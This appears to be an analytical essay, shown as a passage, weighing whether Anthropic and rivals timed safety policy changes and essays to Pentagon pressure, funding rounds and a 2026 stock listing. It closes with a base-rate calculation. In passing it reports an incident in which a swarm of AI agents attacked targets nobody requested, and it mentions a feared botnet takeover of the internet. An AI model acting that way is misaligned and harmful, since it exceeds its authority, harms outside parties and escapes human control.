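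The roadmap's goals include finding more weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do, and keeping central records of all critical development work. Anthropic promised to grade its own progress publicly. It must explain in the risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board must approve the report.

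The policy requires external review of a report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. None of Anthropic's models required a review in February, although the company was already running pilots.

### The surrounding events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position relative to the new policy |
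|---|---|---|
| Earlier in February | Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | Before |
| 19–20 February | Scheduled dates of the New Delhi summit | Ended 4 days before |
| 24 February | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and set a deadline | Same day |
| 26 February | Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand | 2 days after |
| 27 February | The deadline expired and the government acted against Anthropic | 3 days after |

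Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun well before that week. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported by 15 February that negotiations had lasted months. Scientific American traced the escalation to a 3 January raid on Venezuela in which US forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

News reports differ slightly on when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN story, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, puts it on Tuesday in one paragraph and on the day before the policy change in another. Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) dates it to Tuesday 24 February, the day of the policy change. The deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday, a time Fortune (2026) attributed to Axios and the Associated Press.

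Anthropic published the policy four days after the summit. No public evidence suggests that it chose this timing to avoid discussing the Seoul commitments with ministers, though a company about to drop its pause commitment might have wanted to, because the Seoul commitments contain a similar promise. Anthropic also explained the change publicly and at length, as those commitments require.

### Pentagon pressure

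In an early version of its story, carried by CP24 as *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), CNN reported that it was "not clear" whether the policy change was related to the meeting. CNN's updated story, by Duffy and Eadicicco, quotes a source familiar with the matter as saying that the two were separate. Anthropic also told the Wall Street Journal that they were unrelated, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*.

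Gizmodo nevertheless found it hard not to connect them, though it conceded that Anthropic might have made the change that week anyway. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Pentagon. Neither the denial nor the omission is strong evidence of whether the two were linked. Anthropic would probably have denied a link either way, and if there was none, it had little reason to discuss a military contract in a post about catastrophic risk.

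Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The scaling policy contains neither restriction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's separate Usage Policy. Dropping the pause commitment therefore did not meet any demand Hegseth is known to have made.

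Anthropic also kept its two limits after publishing the new policy. On 26 February, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington let the designation stand while a parallel case continued, according to Hendrix.

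A company that wanted to appease the Pentagon would more plausibly have made concessions on its rules for military use, which were the ones under negotiation. There is some evidence that Anthropic offered such a concession. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that the company was willing to make an exception for missile defence, a use the Pentagon had asked about in December.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker suspicion that Anthropic wanted to seem less obstructive to an administration that disliked AI regulation, or to assure a military customer that it would not suddenly stop developing new models. But version 3.0 would have been an odd way to win the administration's favour, because in it Anthropic recommended that independent bodies should judge whether every leading developer's systems are safe, ideally as part of national regulation.

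Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed the change with TIME, which published an exclusive at 3 p.m. Eastern time that Tuesday, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Companies that want the press to overlook an announcement don't usually give a magazine an interview about it. The interview is therefore evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was hiding bad news behind a confrontation that made it look principled, although AI researchers were applauding its position on military use the same day. The overlap also worked against Anthropic, since several headlines presented the dropped promise and the Pentagon dispute as one story.

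### Competition, regulation and approaching thresholds

Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had recently made similar arguments.

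This argument also suits Anthropic commercially, because a company worth $380 billion has an obvious reason not to promise to stop making its product. Anthropic had a reason to drop the promise whether it cared mainly about safety or about sales, so the change does not show which mattered more. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, favoured a commercial explanation, telling CNN that the shift reflected confidence in the product rather than military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

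The funding round does little to explain the date, because investors had committed their money while the old policy was still in force. Anthropic could have told them privately about the revision, or waited until the round was over to avoid awkward questions, but there is no public evidence of either.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited an assessment by the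 research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against state-backed theft was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) the same day. He wrote that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery and had not prompted the revision, and that his main motive was to correct design flaws. In a footnote, he acknowledged that his account of what had changed differed from the leadership's, and said he believed both were honest. If he is right about regulation, its absence helps explain what Anthropic changed but not why it made the changes in early 2026.

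A better explanation for the rough timing is that the old promise might soon have taken effect. Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next important thresholds within two years. He thought the required security would be impossible to achieve by then without a pause that could last years. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below it. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

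A critic could say that Anthropic abandoned its promise just as it was about to matter. Karnofsky would partly agree, since he wanted to make the change before the old rules forced a decision. He thought waiting until the last moment would signal to rivals that they could scrap safety commitments once these became inconvenient. The two sides differ mainly on whether a pause by one company would have reduced risk. The critic must believe it would, either because Anthropic's own models would be dangerous or because stopping would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expected other developers to exploit a pause and governments to dismiss it as alarmism, though he accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances.

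### What the drafting history shows

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared. He called the revision a "very long and effortful process" and said he wished it had gone faster. People who previewed the policy and its accompanying documents gave him private feedback, including many questions about how different audiences would interpret the announcement.

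If this account is accurate, drafting began before the February ultimatum and the $30 billion round, so neither can have prompted the revision. The public dispute with the Pentagon is also unlikely to have prompted it. These events could still have led Anthropic to speed up, delay or edit the document.

Karnofsky is an Anthropic employee defending his own project, so his account alone is not enough. But the people who saw the previews could contradict him if Anthropic had removed the pause commitment only in the last few days. The documents published with the policy also support his account. They included a roadmap and a first risk report, which was more than 100 pages long according to the newsletter *AI #157*. Karnofsky wrote that his team had asked the people responsible for each roadmap goal whether it was achievable. Anthropic could not have done all this between a meeting with Hegseth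 and the publication of TIME's article that afternoon.

The drafts are not public, however. A dated draft from 2025 without the pause commitment would show that Anthropic had decided on the main change before the dispute escalated. Karnofsky's post shows that he wanted such a change early on, but not when the company's leaders agreed to it.

Long preparation is also weak evidence about why Anthropic chose that exact day, because a company with a finished document has more freedom to choose a date than one that is still writing. Anthropic could presumably have delayed the policy by a week once it knew about the meeting with Hegseth. It may have gone ahead because it had already agreed a date with TIME, because it didn't expect people to connect the two stories, or because it thought the day suited it. The first reason seems the most likely, but Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose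 24 February.

### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive after studying the policy. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have attracted intense scrutiny, and they doubted that admitting high risk in a risk report would attract as much. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency.

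They were less troubled by the lost commitment than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They saw three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, but thought Anthropic could easily have added firm promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its roadmap goals. They objected that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

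Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accusing Anthropic of abandoning many of its commitments and examining how far this amounted to breaking promises. He thought the company had replaced barriers to releasing a model with its own judgement about whether the benefits exceeded the risks. But he considered breaking commitments openly "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", and especially better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

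Mowshowitz's comparison suggests that the revision would have been most damaging to Anthropic if it had come just before the release of a model that the old policy would have blocked. Anthropic said it had not reached that point, and Williams and Freund agreed that it had not lowered its existing safeguards. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed the ambiguous thresholds.

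### The revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Stated that Anthropic might pause in cases the policy did not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
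| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefined the threshold for automated research and changed who sees full risk reports |

Version 3.1 addressed the most disputed point without reversing it. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it had not promised to. This may have reassured readers who thought the company had ruled out pauses, but Anthropic could keep a promise to consider pausing without ever doing so. It called the changes in that version mostly clarifications.

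External review became somewhat stronger because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now ask for a review even when the policy does not require one. Management no longer has sole control over when outsiders examine its reasoning, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic judges itself.

The July changes were mixed. Anthropic now has to disclose publicly, in general terms, when it has removed material from a risk report. But it no longer has to show the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic also specified that the test for "dramatic acceleration" is not met if other factors keep the overall rate of progress constant or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. A model could still cross the threshold if it could replace all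 of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The remaining promises to delay a model, and the duty to seek external review, apply only above that threshold.

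## Funding rounds and stock-market listings

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month it raised $30 billion, though investors had already committed the money. Other safety publications have come out around the time of fundraising.

How much a safety publication could influence investors depends on who they are. In a private round, a few professional investors negotiate with the company and can ask to see almost anything. In a stock-market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, the buyers include members of the public, who rely mostly on published information.

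### Two private rounds

Anthropic published its first scaling policy on 19 September 2023. Six days later, Amazon announced plans to invest up to $4 billion in the company. The timing fits the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to look responsible before accepting the investment.

But the deal also made Amazon Anthropic's main cloud provider and committed Anthropic to using Amazon's chips. Companies usually need months to negotiate such terms, so Amazon had very likely decided on the deal before 19 September. It could also have asked for a draft of the policy under a confidentiality agreement, in which case it learned nothing new from the publication. And an investor hoping for fast growth had little reason to want the policy's pause commitment.

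The policy also came two weeks after the British government began talks with companies about the Bletchley summit. Similarly, on 27 October, the day the government listed the companies' safety policies, news broke that Google would invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic, though the investment isn't needed to explain why Anthropic answered the government's request.

The second pair is weaker. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank on 31 March 2025 and published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April. The investors had already agreed to the terms, so the framework came too late to persuade them. SoftBank could reduce its investment if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year, but no comparable condition about safety is known. The release of o3 the next day more likely prompted the revision. The two events in the pair were 15 days apart, so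 an analyst using a 14-day window would not count them.

A newsletter essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, traces Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy over several years and states that "every step happened at a higher valuation". In October 2024, within a week of version 2.0 of the policy, SaferAI cut its grade for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. SaferAI cut the grade again a year later, to 1.7. Anthropic's value meanwhile rose by more than $900 billion.

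Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, however, so anything it did later, including any change that made the policy stricter, happened at a higher valuation. The falling grades may even count against the idea that companies publish safety documents to raise money. Investors kept paying more while an independent assessor gave Anthropic lower grades, which suggests that they gave little attention to the quality of its policy, though they may still have wanted it to have one.

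Fundraising can also affect safety without affecting any publication date. In February 2025, days before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Any pressure from the round would have fallen on the staff deciding whether the model was ready, and would not show up in a list of publication dates.

### The filings of June 2026

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed before OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026). It gave no price or number of shares and said that the listing would depend on market conditions. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially by 11 June.

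Both companies spent the same fortnight warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation. Anthropic published the paper "When AI builds itself" in the first week of June. A policy essay by Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was online by 10 June. In it, he compared political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. OpenAI proposed its national rules for frontier AI on 2 June. Both companies also released their most powerful models so far and offered developers free tools.

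Stan saw a tension between warning about rapid progress and speeding it up. That is a fair criticism of the companies' conduct, but it would apply equally to warnings published in March. The new models explain the timing at least as well as the filings do, because the warnings were about what such models could do. Early June was also rather early for an attempt to influence buyers of the companies' shares, since Anthropic's did not begin trading for another 171 days.

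A warning can still help a company sell shares, because calling its technology dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype. Members of the public could not ask for private documents, as Amazon could in 2023, so the company's publications were more likely to influence them.

The long wait before the listing makes the dates of Anthropic's safety publications harder to interpret. Anthropic publishes so often that it could hardly have avoided releasing something about safety between June and November, before the listing.

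### The essay of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of about 3,800 words, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

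He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

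Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training.

Three rivals endorsed the essay that day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

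On the same Saturday, Fortune published an interview it had held with Altman the day before. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". But Ma (2026) noted in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that, according to the New York Times, OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 since June. A major consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares had jumped and quickly fallen. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but he was giving a new reason for a delay that was already likely.

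Altman's statement also put pressure on a competitor. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) suggested that it was now up to Amodei to respond, as he had just called for a slowdown while preparing to list his company. Altman said he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

### Why that week

On Tuesday 8 September, shortly before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in a public post. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and called for a pause. The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents were still in the news. According to Berkowitz, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The midterm elections were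 less than eight weeks away, and Anthropic was preparing its listing.

Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Congress explain why Amodei published that week better than the listing does. Investors had known about the listing since June, and it was still 68 days away. Amodei could have written 3,800 words in the four days after the resignation or hurried to finish an essay he had already begun. He linked to METR's 26 August investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so he must have completed the text after that date. This fits his account that the incident was one of two things that changed his mind.

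The endorsements are also evidence against the listing as the main cause. Of the four companies whose leaders supported pacing that Saturday, only Anthropic still planned to list in 2026. SpaceX and Google's parent company were already public, and OpenAI had just ruled out listing that year. Musk and Altman were very unlikely to be trying to raise Anthropic's share price. But a short public message takes almost no effort, so their support shows little about how much any of them would give up.

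All four companies had a reason to worry about regulation. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. Such positioning would be aimed at Congress, and the companies could have adopted it without any share sale.

### What the companies stood to gain

Garance Burke's Associated Press analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), identified possible political and financial motives. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Burke wrote that the companies had treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team,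 objected that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI.

Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks it invented its concern because of the listing, but it doesn't explain why the concern became so much more urgent in September. Amodei gives reasons for that in his essay.

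Whether alarm about AI would help a listing at all is uncertain. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, collected arguments on both sides two days after the essay:

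| How the safety debate could help the listing | How it could hurt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could argue that the transparency of a public company improves safety | It raised new questions about product liability |
| Slower development could reduce spending on computing | Pacing could delay new models |
| Regulation could favour Anthropic over its competitors | Investors could not know what new rules would require |

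OpenAI and Anthropic could each present their plans as good for safety. Altman wanted to do the work as a private company, while Anthropic could say that going public would make it more open. At least one of these arguments was probably self-serving.

Primack also thought that Anthropic still needed the money, and the prospectus later partly supported this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand but had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. It was in no danger of running out of money soon, but it could not pay for that computing from its existing cash.

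Amodei wrote in his essay that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This claim could have reassured investors directly, because the leader stays ahead if every competitor slows down equally.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) raised this conflict of interest without assuming bad faith. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. His main question was whether the industry should regulate itself at all, which remains a question even if Amodei was completely sincere.

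The essay also caused Anthropic political trouble. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China and, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), lashed out at the company, which had been in conflict with his administration since February. Executives who cared only about a smooth listing would probably have avoided another quarrel with the president two months before it.

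David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Sacks's test is useful because it concerns conduct, but failing it would not prove his conclusion. Amodei argued that most of the benefit depends on coordination, since other developers could overtake a company that slowed down alone. Someone who sincerely believed this would also refuse to slow down first. Slowing down alone would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because the company would be accepting a disadvantage that its rivals could avoid.

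### Proposals that were older than the alarm

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing joint oversight before September. In CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) reported that an essay Hassabis published in July had prompted the three companies to hold talks about an industry standards body, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also places the talks before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

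The three chief proponents had also published competing plans by the middle of July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them:

| Proponent | Model for the new body | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The US aviation regulator | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
| Hassabis | The industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers | Voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model |
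| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies |

The proposals make it unlikely that the companies developed their September positions in response to Coxon or the elections. The listing could still have influenced those positions, since Anthropic filed its draft before any of the known July texts. But Hassabis's essay started the talks, and his company had no listing to prepare for.

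Later reporting gives some support to the charge that AI companies want to write their own rules. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were planning to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. In July, Hassabis had wanted the federal government to supervise it. The companies may have gone ahead alone because the administration was unwilling to take part, but their plan would still give them more control than his original proposal.

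### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic kept the one promise it had made unilaterally. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had employee-like access to the company. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

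OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
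| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |
| Own listing | 35 days later | None planned for 2026 |

OpenAI's agreements are a useful comparison because the company took a similar step with no upcoming listing of its own. A rival's example or government pressure could explain both companies' actions. Amodei later noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

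Anthropic may still have wanted the evaluators in place before it sold shares. That would be less troubling than timing a mere announcement to the sale, since METR's staff can look for problems and report them after the sale. However, the arrangement does not slow development. Amodei presented it as a way to verify promises about pacing, and as of October Anthropic had made none.

### What a company may say before a listing

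US securities law gives a company reasons to change the timing and wording of its public statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it has publicly filed its prospectus, and a confidential draft does not count. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview or essay that stirs up interest in the shares can break the rule even if it never mentions a price.

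There are several exceptions:

- Rule 135 allows a short notice that a company plans to sell shares. Anthropic used it on 1 June, which is why the announcement contained so little.
- The company may sound out large institutional investors privately.
- It may continue to release ordinary factual information about its business, of the kind it normally gives to customers.
- It may publish statements more than 30 days before the public filing if they do not refer to the share sale and it takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating during the last 30 days.

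After the public filing, the company can promote the shares orally, but it can make written offers only in forms that the law permits, chiefly the prospectus. It cannot complete sales until the SEC declares the filing effective. A company that breaks these rules risks a delay and may have to buy back shares. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

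| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from the start of trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential filing | 171 days before |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | 68 days before |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces its embedded evaluators | 35 days before |
| 26 October | The prospectus becomes public | 24 days before |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
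| 30 November | Amodei publishes the second essay | 11 days after |

Amodei published his essay 44 days before the public filing, two weeks earlier than the 30-day limit required. There is no sign that he rushed to meet the limit, and Anthropic may not yet have known exactly when it would file. The October announcement fell within the 30 days. Anthropic could argue that news about its evaluators was ordinary business information or was unrelated to selling shares.

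Restrictions on what a company can say before a listing make it harder to infer its motives from when it publishes, because lawyers may tell it to publish early, wait until after the listing or say nothing. Legal advice could therefore explain a cluster of safety posts shortly before the restricted period, and a gap before a listing would not show that the company had lost interest in safety.

### Liability for the prospectus

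People who buy the company's shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one whose absence made it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use this defense. A separate law protects listed companies from lawsuits over some forecasts, but not those made in initial public offerings.

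Amodei's essay carries less legal risk. The general ban on securities fraud can apply to public statements outside a prospectus, but investors who sue under it have to show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. That would be hard to show for a prediction about rogue agents or an opinion on how fast an industry should move.

The possible damages are also far larger than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation of its AI law. Buyers can recover at most the offering price of their shares. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so its theoretical maximum liability is about $81 billion. Actual damages would almost certainly be much smaller, since they depend on how far the shares fall and whether buyers can prove that something was misleading.

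This liability encourages companies to warn about everything that might go wrong and to promise very little. It helps explain the length of Anthropic's risk section, which was 90 pages according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The length shows that Anthropic's lawyers were thorough, but it is weak evidence of how worried the company's leaders are.

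### The prospectus and the essay compared

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks. Anthropic could hardly have left out catastrophic risk after Amodei's September essay, because shareholders might later have accused it of concealing what its chief executive believed.

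Reporters found these warnings remarkably extreme, but Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger. In his view, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in impersonal language, treated controlling AI mostly as a routine problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. Both reactions are reasonable, because a warning about human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus but mild compared with an essay in which Amodei said that the internet might be at risk within a year.

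The table compares the essay with Mowshowitz's interpretation of the prospectus.

| Subject | Essay, 12 September | Prospectus, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A specific scenario, possible in 6 to 12 months | Acknowledged, but briefly |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic commits itself alone | Anthropic keeps the commitment |
| Slower development | Necessary, through coordination | Only if the whole industry takes part |
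| AI that builds better AI | To be pursued "very carefully, if at all" | Central to the business plan |

The essay and the prospectus agree on what Anthropic promised, though the prospectus makes the limits of the promise clearer. Amodei had said from the start that the second step required coordination across the industry, so readers who took the essay as a pledge that Anthropic would slow down alone had misunderstood it.

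What Anthropic told investors differed more seriously from what it told the public on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had told the public that the same process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. A company could hold both views if it thought the process was dangerous but expected others to pursue it anyway. Even so, Anthropic mainly stressed the need to succeed when addressing investors and the need for restraint when addressing the public.

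The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic intends to do, because the company faces heavy liability for misleading investors about its plans. It is a poorer guide to the danger, because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares and requires a company to discuss harm to the public only so far as that harm could affect the investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

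### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The alarm in September evidently did not deter investors, but nobody can tell how it affected the share price.

Companies usually remain cautious in public for 25 days after such a listing, while dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers. Amodei published his second essay after only 11 days. In it, he outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. He also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken in the same direction, and news coverage of the essay led with a delay to Anthropic's training. This partly meets Sacks's challenge, though Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

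The date of the second essay counts against two of the suspicions about the first. By 30 November, the midterm elections were almost four weeks past and Anthropic had sold its shares. If Amodei had raised the alarm mainly to influence voters or attract buyers for the listing, he would have had little reason to go further in the second essay. The date does not count against the suspicion of regulatory capture, because Congress had still not passed a law and Amodei was proposing what to put in it.

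## Whether publication dates cluster more than chance would produce

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety publications cluster around summits, legislation or fundraising. Arguments about timing usually rest on a single pair of dates, such as those of Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's listing. Even a suspicious-looking pair doesn't show how often such pairs would occur by chance.

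The most useful data are the dates Zhu collected for twelve companies' frameworks, but Zhu did not compare them with outside events. In climate policy, Green, Hale and Arceo (2025), in *The net zero wave*, recorded when states and the world's largest listed firms adopted net zero targets between 2015 and 2023. Adoption closely followed international campaigns, especially the United Nations process. As in the AI cases, the motive is unclear, because a firm may pledge during a campaign to look good or because the campaign persuaded it.

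In *Conflict, the media, and public opinion*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2016) used a stricter test to examine whether the Israeli military timed attacks for days when other stories would dominate American television news. They selected predictable political and sports events, such as elections, that did crowd out other news. The probability of an Israeli attack was 53.2% on the day before such an event, against 38.7% on other days. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Most arguments about AI companies lack a comparable baseline for how often the companies publish when no summit, legislation or fundraising is near.

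### The base rate

A window of 14 days on either side of an event is 29 days long, including the day of the event. A publication date unrelated to the event has a 29/365 chance, or about 8%, of falling inside the window.

With more events, it is easier to start with the chance of missing them all. A random date misses one event with probability 1 − w/365, where w is the length of the window in days. If E events fall independently and at random through the year, the date misses all of them with probability (1 − w/365)^E. The base rate is the chance that it does not:

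**1 − (1 − w/365)^E**

| Events in the year | 7-day window | 29-day window | 61-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 9% | 34% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 84% |
| 20 | 32% | 81% | 97% |

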